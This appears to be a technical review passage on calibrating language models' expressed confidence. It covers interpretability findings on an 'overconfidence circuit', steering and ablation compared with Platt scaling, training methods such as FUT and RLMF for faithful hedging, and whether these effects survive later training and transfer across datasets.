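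To find the responsible components, they estimated how much each connection in the model contributes to the change in this measure. They multiplied how much the connection's signal differs between the wrong and the correct answer by how strongly the logit difference responds to that signal. They averaged this response over a series of steps from one version to the other. Measuring it at a single point can miss an important connection that is already fully active, because a small further change has no effect.

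The researchers found a small set of feed-forward blocks and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, that push the rating up at the last token of the prompt. Cutting them removed 74–79% of the confidence signal. The researchers had picked these components for their estimated effect on that signal, so some reduction was expected, but the result confirms that the estimates were largely right.

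Most of these components are not the ones that recall the answer. The researchers ran the same search for the components behind the answer in Qwen on PopQA, and the overlap they report implies that the two top-ten lists share three components. Teplica and colleagues had found that a model's internal uncertainty arises in much the same places as its answers. The components that produce the rating seem to be elsewhere, which may be one reason the rating reflects that uncertainty so poorly.

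However, truth injection changes both whether the answer is correct and whether it is the one the model gave. The paper's control experiments separate these two changes by substituting other answers, and they indicate that the circuit responds to the model's own answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct. The name "overconfidence circuit" is therefore slightly misleading. These components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and this looks like overconfidence because the researchers searched only among wrong answers.

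*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models and found a related bias. The models expressed up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from the user. Only the apparent author changed, so this bias can't explain the whole effect of truth injection. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating significantly reduced overconfidence, and it requires no access to activations.

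When the researchers repeated their search on cases where the correct answer *raised* confidence, they found a circuit of mainly attention heads, and none of its top components were among the top ten of the first circuit. They take this as a sign that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. The result also means that a model's rating can depend on quite different components for different questions, and turning down the first set does not strengthen the second.

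### Turning the rating down

*Wired for Overconfidence* tests two ways of weakening the circuit. *Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average, which erases everything specific to the question. *Steering* takes the average difference between a component's output with the model's wrong answer and its output with the correct one, then subtracts a fixed multiple α of that difference from the component's output at the last token.

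Ablation and steering can both greatly reduce ECE, but steering was more dependable. Ablation cut ECE by 97% for Llama on PopQA but by only 3% on MMLU. Steering usually worked best at an α of about 0.5 or 0.6, and calibration worsened at higher values.

An appendix compares these results with ordinary *post-hoc calibration*, which adjusts the model's ratings afterwards without changing the model. Platt scaling, for example, uses questions with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that maps ratings to accuracy. The table shows the ECE for four cases.

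| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Ablation | Best steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.374 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling beat both interventions in every comparison, even though the comparisons favoured steering. The steering column shows results for the strength that did best on the full dataset, whereas the researchers tested Platt scaling on questions they hadn't used to fit it. Steering also doesn't avoid the need for known answers, since truth injection requires them too.

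The researchers say they weren't trying to outperform these methods. They present the lower ECE as further evidence that the circuit causes the high ratings, which is reasonable. But fitting a curve is an easier and more effective way to get better confidence scores in practice.

### A good score for saying nothing

A low ECE can hide a complete lack of information, as it did for the imaginary model that always reported 70%. If a model rates its confidence at 20% on every question and gets 20% of them right, its ECE is again 0 and its AUROC 0.5. The Brier score is

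0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

which looks excellent next to the scores of 0.45 or more that both models had on NQ-Open before steering. Researchers know about this trap: *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both report AUROC alongside ECE because of it.

*Wired for Overconfidence* reports ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC. Its lowest ECE for Llama on PopQA is 0.018, from ablation, with a Brier score of 0.161. The published calibration figures imply that the model got about 20% of these questions right. A constant confidence of 20% would therefore score almost the same on both measures. The ablated model's ratings may still have varied, but they can't have separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

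With steering at a strength of 0.5, Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.146, only about 9% lower than the constant forecast's. Ratings can score lower than a constant forecast only if they are higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones, so these ratings did carry some information about which answers were right.

We can apply the same test to Qwen steered at 0.8 on PopQA, where its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170. A model that always gave 0 confidence would get exactly these scores if it was right 17% of the time, because both measures would then equal its accuracy. On NQ-Open, the two scores at that strength were 0.201 and 0.204, which by the same reasoning puts Qwen's accuracy at roughly 20%. For MMLU, we can compare against a model that always gives 50% confidence, because its Brier score is exactly 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

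| Model and dataset | Best Brier score with steering | Constant forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.146 | about 0.16 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.159 | about 0.16 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.242 | at most 0.25 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.263 | at most 0.25 |

Only the first row shows a clear advantage. Qwen's best result on MMLU is worse than the result of assigning 50% confidence to every answer. The circuit could still explain why the ratings are high, but this result is a reason not to call the resulting confidence scores useful. Platt scaling can also achieve a low ECE without producing useful scores, because when the ratings are uninformative, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and gives every answer about the same number.

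Miao and Ungar's results need this check too. A constant rating would have an ECE of 0 on their data, which is better than all three steered models. Their Brier scores after steering, 0.021 to 0.035, aren't comparable with the much higher ones above, because they compare a question's average rating with its accuracy over 50 attempts. A rating of 50% on a question the model gets right half the time therefore scores a perfect 0, while its ordinary Brier score would be 0.25.

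There is good reason to think the steered ratings vary with accuracy. The probe predicted 55% of the variation in accuracy in Qwen, and a rating that followed the probe exactly would do the same. The paper reports neither an AUROC nor the score of a constant forecast, so it is unknown how much of this predictive power remains after steering.

### One push for all, or one for each question

The two methods differ most in whether the push depends on the question. The next table shows four invented questions, two of which the model gets right. Its confidence ratings are all far too high and don't help identify the right answers. A fixed push lowers every rating by 35 points, while a per-question push moves each rating to a probe's estimate.

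| Question | Right? | Original rating | After a fixed push | After a per-question push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 90 | 55 | 80 |
| B | Yes | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| C | No | 90 | 55 | 60 |
| D | No | 80 | 45 | 20 |
| Average | 50% | 85 | 50 | 50 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Both pushes lower the average confidence to the true accuracy of 50%. The fixed push keeps the ratings in the same order, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that moving all confidences by the same amount never changes the AUROC. In a real model the shift won't be exactly even, and a strong push can drive many ratings down to 0, making them indistinguishable.

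The per-question push has an AUROC of 0.75 because that is the probe's AUROC. It still scores the wrong answer C above the right answer B because the probe does, and a more precise push would not fix this.

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of push on mathematics problems. The models wrote their reasoning, then an answer, and then "yes" or "no" to indicate whether they were confident. Qwen3-4B said "yes" for 97.5% of its answers. A probe estimated the chance that a "yes" was about to follow a wrong answer. If the estimate was 50% or more, the method rescaled the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers, by an amount that grew with the estimate. Li and colleagues had trained the scaling factors to change "yes" to "no" after wrong answers and keep "yes" after correct ones. The rescaling happens after the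 model has written its answer, so it can't change the answer.

| Model and method | ECE | AUROC | Wrong "yes" changed to "no" | Right "yes" changed to "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, no steering | 21.9% | 0.665 | | |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed push | 21.9% | 0.667 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, per-question push | 11.7% | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no steering | 26.3% | 0.768 | | |
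| Gemma 3 4B, fixed push | 26.2% | 0.768 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, per-question push | 16.9% | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |

The rise in AUROC distinguishes this result from the others in this section, because no constant or uniform shift could produce it. The intervention switches more right "yes" ratings to "no" than the last column suggests, because right ratings are far more common than wrong ones. If about 78% of Qwen's "yes" ratings were right, as its ECE suggests, then roughly 30% of the ratings that switched to "no" had been right. Intervening on five earlier tokens instead of the last one switched only 5.1% of the right "yes" ratings, but it also corrected fewer of the wrong ones (63.3%).

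The fixed push is a poor comparison because it changed almost nothing, even at the best strength Li and colleagues tried. It was probably too weak to test the effect of a uniform shift.

Steering raised AUROC by 0.24 in Qwen and by 0.05 in Gemma. The probe also separated right from wrong "yes" answers less well in Gemma than in Qwen, at nearly every layer and token. This fits the idea that the internal signal limits how much steering can improve the confidence scores.

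## Training models to hedge faithfully, and what survives later training

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it affects the model's wording only while someone applies it, and it requires access to the activations. Training a model to hedge changes the weights, so anyone who runs the model gets the hedges without steering. Training can also be used on closed models through a developer's fine-tuning service. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. However, later training adjusts the same weights and may undo the change.

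### Fine-tuning on the model's own agreement

*Faithful Uncertainty Tuning* (FUT) teaches a model to hedge by using its own answers as training data. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to a question.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this step, because at least 98% of their short answers made only one claim.)
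3. Set the confidence in each claim to the share of the other samples that don't contradict it.
4. Look up the hedge for that confidence in a table drawn from research on how people interpret such phrases, and add it to the answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on all of the hedged answers.

Suppose again that five of ten answers name Bournemouth, three name Norwich and two name Swindon. Four of the other nine samples agree with each Bournemouth answer, so its confidence is 4/9, or 0.44, and the table gives "possible". The Norwich answers get 2/9 and "unlikely", and the Swindon answers get 1/9 and "almost impossible". All ten go into the training data, so half the training answers still name Bournemouth. In theory, the model learns to add hedges without changing how often it gives each answer.

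In the *interweave* version, a second model works the hedge into the sentence. The *postfix* version appends a sentence such as "It is possible." The researchers trained three models on 5,654 PopQA questions and measured faithfulness with cMFG, the score that compares wording with the model's confidence at every confidence level.

| cMFG on PopQA | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
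| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, postfix | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, interweave | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The larger OLMo did almost as well on NQ-Open (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77), which it was not trained on. A different set of hedges gave 0.80 on PopQA, so the choice of phrases doesn't seem to matter much.

A model that always gave the same middling hedge would score 0.75, but the tuned OLMo's hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain". Using the same mix of hedges at random would have scored about 0.63, counting each hedge as the midpoint of its range. The actual score of 0.78 suggests that the hedges follow the model's confidence, though far from perfectly. Where the interweave version did worse than the untuned model, the largest drops came on questions where the model was confident but now hedged too much.

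The tuned model's wording can be odd. On PopQA, 54% of its answers had one of the two lowest hedges, as in "almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". This conveys the right probability under the definition of faithfulness, but it reads like a denial. A person who thought a name had a 10–20% chance of being right would probably say "maybe" or "I don't know" instead.

Like MUC, FUT can't catch errors that a model makes every time, and its training data even labels them "certain".

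### Whether the answers change

To check whether FUT had changed the model's answers, Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo before tuning and 20 after, and grouped all 40 by meaning. They calculated the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share before and after tuning. If Bournemouth fell from 50% to 40%, Norwich rose from 30% to 40%, and the other answers' shares stayed the same, the distance would be 0.1. The distances were close to those between two sets of samples from the untuned model, so tuning changed the answers little more than resampling did.

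Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points across the three datasets compared with the ordinary prompt. It fell by 1.8 to 6.9 points compared with a prompt asking for hedges, which is the closer alternative for someone who wants them. The scoring is lenient because an answer counts as right if it contains the correct name anywhere. This favours long answers that mention several names, and it would also accept a sentence that calls the right answer almost impossible.

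A later test of FUT was less reassuring. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) applied FUT to two other models and tested them on ten datasets. Llama 3.1 8B kept its average accuracy of 31%, but Qwen3-8B fell from 55% to 38%. Several of these datasets require reasoning, and fine-tuning on one-sentence trivia answers may have made Qwen less likely to work through the problems.

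### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues propose a different training method, *reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback* (RLMF). The model generates a group of answers to each question, with a confidence score after each sentence. Each answer receives a reward based partly on how closely its scores match the agreement among samples, whether it is correct, and whether it follows the required format. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

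The new ingredient is a second judgement. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and the researchers compare this prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group average, the method multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. Suppose four of an answer's five scores are faithful, so the actual share is 0.8. A prediction of 0.6 gives Z = 0.96 and multiplies the excess by 1.96. Even a poor prediction of 0.1 gives Z = 0.51 and a multiplier of 1.51.

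Before this stage, the model learns the format through ordinary fine-tuning. It then trains on 2,000 PopQA questions, half where it rated its own faithfulness highest and half where it rated it lowest. Another model turns the scores into words by rewriting the answer with suitable hedges. The table shows averages over the ten datasets. The faithfulness metric is cMFG*, a variant that covers only the range of confidence the model uses.

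| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

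RLMF did best in both models, and its advantage over FUT is large. Its gain over the untuned Llama is less certain, because the untuned model's ten scores are identical to those in the earlier MetaFaith paper, which used the older cMFG, so they may not be on the same scale as RLMF's. Plots for PopQA also show expressed confidence following internal confidence across its range, which wouldn't happen if the model always expressed the same confidence.

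RLMF's gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, where the ordinary version left faithfulness slightly below the untuned model's. In Llama, the gain was 9%. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-assessment. The multiplier stays above 1.5 unless the prediction is off by more than 0.7, so in practice RLMF gives much more weight to above-average faithfulness whether or not the model judges itself well. The comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of this extra weight from the effect of self-assessment, but a training run that multiplied every above-average excess by the same constant would.

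RLMF also rewards correctness, so it isn't meant to leave the answers unchanged. Llama's accuracy rose by ten points, though ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly the same gain. Agreement among samples also became a better predictor of accuracy, with its Brier score falling from 0.33 to 0.26 in Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 in Qwen. The training therefore changed the models' internal uncertainty as well as the uncertainty they expressed.

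### Prompts and rewriting

Prompting takes fewer resources than the other options. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a strong model to write a system prompt that describes the target model as having good insight into its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On PopQA, a simple request to express uncertainty gave a cMFG of 0.57 in GPT-4o mini and 0.60 in Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the *MetaFaith* prompts raised these scores to 0.75 and about 0.73. Prompts that kept the examples but dropped the description of insight achieved between half and four-fifths of the gain in the four models tested.

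Part of the gain could also come from hedging everything moderately. That would fit Liu and Cohan's finding that a prompt of this kind made a model's hedges more similar in meaning. However, human raters preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request, with a win rate of 83%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (RALC; Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewrites an answer after the model has given it. It estimates confidence from either the answer's wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 samples, and corrects the estimate with Platt scaling. It then looks up hedges that convey about the same confidence and has a model work them into the text. When it used agreement, RALC cut a version of ECE by 30–62% on average across five models, including when the correction was fitted on a different dataset.

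RALC has a different aim from FUT. Yeh and colleagues also use the word "faithfulness", but they measure it against whether the answer is right, not against the model's internal uncertainty. The same three language models scored both the hedges in the lookup list and the rewritten answers. This probably inflates the result, although the researchers checked the models' scores against human ratings.

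The methods differ a lot in where the work falls:

| Method | Access needed | Work beforehand | Extra work per answer | Tested beyond the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering with MUC | Activations | Extract the VUF and fit a detector | Ten samples and a judge, or two probes | VUF moves wording on other trivia sets |
| FUT | Weights or a fine-tuning service | About 15 hours to make the data and 2.5 to train | None | Two other trivia sets, then ten varied datasets |
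| RLMF | Weights | Reinforcement learning with known answers | A rewrite, if hedges must be in words | Nine datasets besides PopQA |
| MetaFaith | A system prompt | Write the prompt | A longer prompt | Ten datasets |
| RALC | Sampled answers | Build the hedge list and fit the correction | 20 samples and a rewrite | Corrections moved among three datasets |

FUT needs no extra computation per answer, which is a considerable advantage over MUC for a model that many people will use. But this advantage depends on the trained behaviour lasting, and one common kind of training seems to counteract that behaviour.

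### Why preference training favours firm answers

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters choose the better of two answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike hedges, the language model can learn to avoid them.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model scored hedged statements lowest. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with strengtheners (words that express certainty) 0.82, and statements with weakeners such as "I think" −1.86. The human raters showed no preference for certainty but were biased against weakeners. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners, while the base and instruction-tuned versions did the reverse.

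*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports the same tendency for stated confidence. Every reward model it tested preferred responses with high confidence scores, to varying degrees. In one set of tests, language models were overconfident on all five datasets after the training. Both studies are from 2024, so their findings may not apply to the reward models in use now.

The effect on faithfulness is less clear. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B after each stage of its training. With the best of several prompts, its cMFG was 0.52 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.53 after preference training and 0.55 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. With no request to hedge, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. These differences are small, but they give no sign that preference training damaged the model's ability to hedge on request. Preference training may mainly reduce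 how often a model hedges without being asked.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones built on the same base and found that reasoning training alone did not make a model's wording more faithful.

If reward models penalise hedges, the order of training matters. Eikema and colleagues applied FUT to models that had already finished their usual training. If a developer applied FUT before preference training, the preference training might reward the model for dropping the hedges.

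### From base models to instruction-tuned ones

Miao and Ungar provide the most direct evidence on whether a confidence direction survives later training. They extracted steering vectors for stated confidence from three base models, then added them to the instruction-tuned version of each model. The table shows the average rating, from 0 to 100, at different steering strengths.

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
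| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.75 | 38.6 | 11.4 | 37.6 |
| −0.5 | 75.5 | 39.2 | 46.7 |
| −0.25 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 63.2 |
| +0.25 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 80.5 |
| +0.5 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 86.6 |
| +0.75 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 90.2 |

Ratings rise with steering strength in all three models, so the direction still works after instruction tuning. Miao and Ungar suggest that the tuned models are overconfident because they fail to express an existing signal, not because they have lost it. The table can't establish this, because it shows only that the direction still changes the rating a model states, and not that the model still has a signal that predicts its accuracy.

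Strong pushes are also hard to interpret. A strength of 0.75 means a vector three-quarters as long as the average activation, which is enough to disturb a model in other ways. If a disturbed model wrote random numbers, its ratings would average about 50, so disruption could account for some of the fall in Qwen's and Mistral's ratings. Random numbers can't explain Llama's drop to 11.4, or the rise in every model when the push is positive.

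The direction survives, but the strength needed to reach a given rating changes. At −0.25, the base version of Llama gave average ratings between 14 and 49, depending on the dataset and the source of the vector, while the tuned version gave 85.8. The tuned version's rating then fell by nearly 47 points between −0.25 and −0.5, whereas Qwen's large drop came between −0.5 and −0.75. Miao and Ungar's calibration method relies on a curve that links strength to rating, and the base model's curve would give badly wrong results for the tuned version. A developer would have to fit a new curve and probably recheck the accuracy probe. Miao and Ungar list calibration results only for base models, so calibration in the tuned versions remains untested.

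Other directions vary in how well they survive later training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base and tuned versions of several models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a truthfulness direction from the base model steered the instruction-tuned version about as well as that version's own direction did. The direction for refusing harmful requests did not transfer. Adding the base model's refusal direction made the tuned model refuse only 8% of the harmless test requests, while adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse all of them.

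This matters for the VUF, which may be largely a contrast between answering and declining. It could survive a round of training if it behaves like the truthfulness direction, but researchers would have to extract it again if it behaves like the refusal direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning usually helped other versions of the same model too, which is some encouragement. But later training may disrupt hedging more than mathematical reasoning, because instruction tuning deliberately changes how a model talks to people.

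### After further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can make a model less likely to admit ignorance while leaving intact its internal signal of which questions it can't answer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The model became much less likely to say that it couldn't answer questions with false premises. Probes trained on its activations before fine-tuning could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions afterwards. Just 60 training updates on examples of declining to answer restored much of the lost behaviour.

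Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning impaired the expression of this knowledge, not the knowledge itself. The probes are good evidence that the knowledge survived, though they may be detecting the strange phrasing of unanswerable questions. The quick recovery is weaker evidence, because a model might learn to decline odd questions in 60 updates even if it had never done so before.

They also repaired the model more selectively, by restoring the earlier values of the weights most important for declining to answer, then adjusting those weights to fit the rest. On four of five test sets, this widened the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable questions and how often it declined answerable ones. For questions about concepts that don't exist, the gap grew from 14 to 36 points. But on the false-premise questions it shrank from 23 to 18 points, even though the paper's main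 score improved. The repaired model evidently declined more questions of both kinds there.

Training for calibrated confidence scores may act on the same weak point. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training cut the rate of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 by more than a factor of ten. The changes in the activations suggest that the model already had the signal and learned to translate it better into a score late in its computation. If FUT works the same way, later training could break the hedges by disturbing only that translation, and a short round of retraining might repair them.

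The internal signal can also change, in which case hedges that still match it would be misleading. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked how well confidence scores, such as those based on token probabilities, identified poor outputs during fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a score's quality could drop by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the training data to the next. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that models were better calibrated early in training, and that further training brought small gains in accuracy but much larger calibration errors.

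Later fine-tuning can also make a model's stated confidence less accurate. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised the Brier score of a model's confidence ratings (higher is worse) by 14.7 points in one setting. A method that adapts the size of the training steps to the model's errors limited the rise to 9.1 points.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these fixes lasts over successive versions of a model. The closest evidence covers only one training step, from a base model to an instruction-tuned one or from a general model to a fine-tuned one, and none of it follows a model trained with FUT or RLMF through further training. A basic test would fine-tune a FUT model on an unrelated task, then measure again how much its sampled answers agree and how it hedges. It should use new samples because the old confidence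 values describe the model before fine-tuning. For the VUF, the equivalent test would apply the old vector to the new version at several strengths and compare it with a vector extracted from that version.

Neither the vector nor FUT's training data can realistically be reused with an entirely new model. A vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a model with activations of a different size, and even at the same size, there's no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same directions. The training data would be out of date because its hedges reflect how often the old model's answers agreed with each other. Making new data and retraining took less than a day in Eikema and colleagues' experiments, so for small models it may be easier to repeat FUT after each round of training than to make its effects last.

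## Results on other data, larger models, other languages and longer tasks

The steering experiments on hedging used short factual questions in English, and most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The hedging direction transfers well between sets of trivia questions, but the signals that determine when to hedge transfer less well. There is little or no evidence on other languages, long answers or agents.

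### From one set of trivia to another

Ji and colleagues combined the VUFs from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA for their main results, so those results don't test transfer. In a separate experiment, they used the TriviaQA VUF alone on the other two datasets. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave a confident wrong answer.

| Vector | NQ-Open | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 40.2% | 33.7% |
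| Random vectors | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| TriviaQA VUF | 26.2% | 22.4% |
| Combined VUF | 26.2% | 21.6% |

On NQ-Open, the TriviaQA vector did exactly as well as the combined one. On PopQA, it kept 93% of the combined vector's improvement. We would expect this from the high cosine similarity between the three datasets' VUFs in the middle and later layers. The comparison slightly favors the TriviaQA vector, though, because the combined vector includes it. A vector extracted from PopQA alone would be a better benchmark for PopQA.

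The three datasets are also similar, since they all contain short questions about encyclopedic facts. The result makes it unlikely that the VUF depends on one dataset's phrasing, but it is weak evidence about medical advice or legal questions. The researchers also measured semantic and verbal uncertainty separately on each dataset, so they tested whether the vector transfers, not whether the whole method does.

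### From mathematics to general knowledge

Miao and Ungar tested stated confidence across a larger change of subject. They built a steering vector from competition mathematics problems (MATH) and added it while models rated their confidence on three other datasets. One of these, TruthfulQA, contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The table shows how the average rating changed as they raised the steering strength from −0.75 to +0.75.

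| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 → 76.2 | 6.0 → 76.5 | 5.6 → 75.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1 → 86.4 | 10.8 → 85.0 | 12.9 → 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3 → 68.8 | 52.7 → 64.3 | 52.2 → 62.9 |

In Llama and Mistral, the vector moved ratings across most of the scale, so it can't simply represent mathematical notation. In Qwen, it moved them by only 10 to 12 points, compared with 63 points on MATH.

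Poor transfer may not explain Qwen's results. In a separate experiment, which apparently used a vector from each dataset being tested, Qwen's ratings on TruthfulQA still moved only from 52.6 to 64.1. Miao and Ungar suggest that Qwen's ratings have less room to rise because they start high, but this doesn't explain why the strongest downward push lowered its TruthfulQA ratings by just 7 points. On MATH, Qwen's ratings started even higher, at 66.0, and moved a long way in both directions.

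The two experiments are hard to compare in detail because their unsteered ratings differ. Llama's average on MMLU was 48.5 in one and 18.7 in the other. The vector has no effect at a strength of zero, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the prompt or the choice of questions.

Moving the ratings also doesn't guarantee that they are calibrated. Miao and Ungar reported results for their full calibration method only on MATH. The method needs a curve that links steering strength to the resulting rating, and that curve can change with the data. With the MATH vector at a strength of +0.25, Llama's average rating was 55.1 on MATH but 34.3 on MMLU. A system that used the MATH curve to aim for 55% could therefore miss by about 20 points on MMLU. It would need a new curve for each kind of question, or at least a check that the old one still worked.

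### Knowing when to steer

A hedging method also needs a signal that identifies likely errors, and this signal may transfer worse than the steering vector. In *U-Space*, Braun and colleagues trained each probe to predict whether an answer was right, using 256 labelled responses from one benchmark, then tested it unchanged on three others. The benchmarks covered trivia, olympiad mathematics, graduate-level questions and reasoning across many subjects. The table compares the average AUROC on the original benchmark with the average on the others.

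| Probe | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained linear probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.79 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.62 |
| Difference in means | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.69 |

The trained probes did better than the difference in means on familiar questions but worse on new ones. Gemma's TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on the graduate-level questions, which is chance. A trained probe can use anything that separates right from wrong answers in one benchmark, including topics that happen to be hard for the model. The difference in means is less able to fit such patterns, and its AUROC fell much less on new questions.

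Methods that use a trained probe to select which answers to hedge might therefore select the wrong ones on unfamiliar questions, even if the vector still adds hedges reliably.

Braun and colleagues propose a score that needs no labelled answers. They measure how closely the activation at the end of the model's reasoning lines up with their four uncertainty directions, and multiply this by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The score's AUROC was 0.73 in Gemma, 0.74 in Qwen and 0.66 in Magistral. That is about as good as the transferred difference in means in Gemma, better in Qwen and slightly worse in Magistral.

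### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

Research on other behaviours gives some idea of when steering is likely to fail. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) studied Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. (A different Braun co-wrote *U-Space*.) Earlier work had found that some of these behaviours hardly responded to steering. Even when a behaviour responded on average, steering had no effect or the opposite effect on some questions.

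Each training pair gives a difference between an activation with the behaviour and one without it. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Joschka Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

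Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rises with steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₁ + V₂)

Here μ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and V₁ and V₂ are each group's variances summed over all dimensions. In the two-dimensional example with the noisier second number, μ is (3, 4), so its squared length is 25. The variances in each group are 1 and 4, so V₁ and V₂ are both 5 and the ratio is 25 / (5 + 5) = 2.5.

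Across models, layers and datasets, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. The researchers also created artificial activations with a known feature direction, and the ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A plausible explanation is that a noisy contrast gives a vector that points partly the wrong way, although the evidence from real models is only correlational.

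Neither study tested hedging. The VUF would probably have a high signal-to-noise ratio, but partly because of how Ji and colleagues chose their questions. Suppose a question's average position along the VUF is ten times its verbal uncertainty, with a variance of 1 around that average. If we compare only questions at 0 with questions at 1, the averages are 10 apart and the ratio is 10² / (1 + 1) = 50. If we split questions spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, the averages are 5 apart, each group's variance rises to about 3.1, and the ratio is only about 4, even though the direction is the same. A high ratio for the VUF would therefore be weak evidence of how well it works for questions with moderate doubt.

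Agreement among the differences is a better test, but it needs matched pairs, and the VUF is calculated by comparing groups of unrelated questions. Miao and Ungar's prompts would provide such pairs because they draw high and low ratings for the same question. The box puzzles would too, because they include two versions of a story that differ by one premise. Calculating the agreement separately for different kinds of question could help predict the kinds for which hedging will respond poorly to steering.

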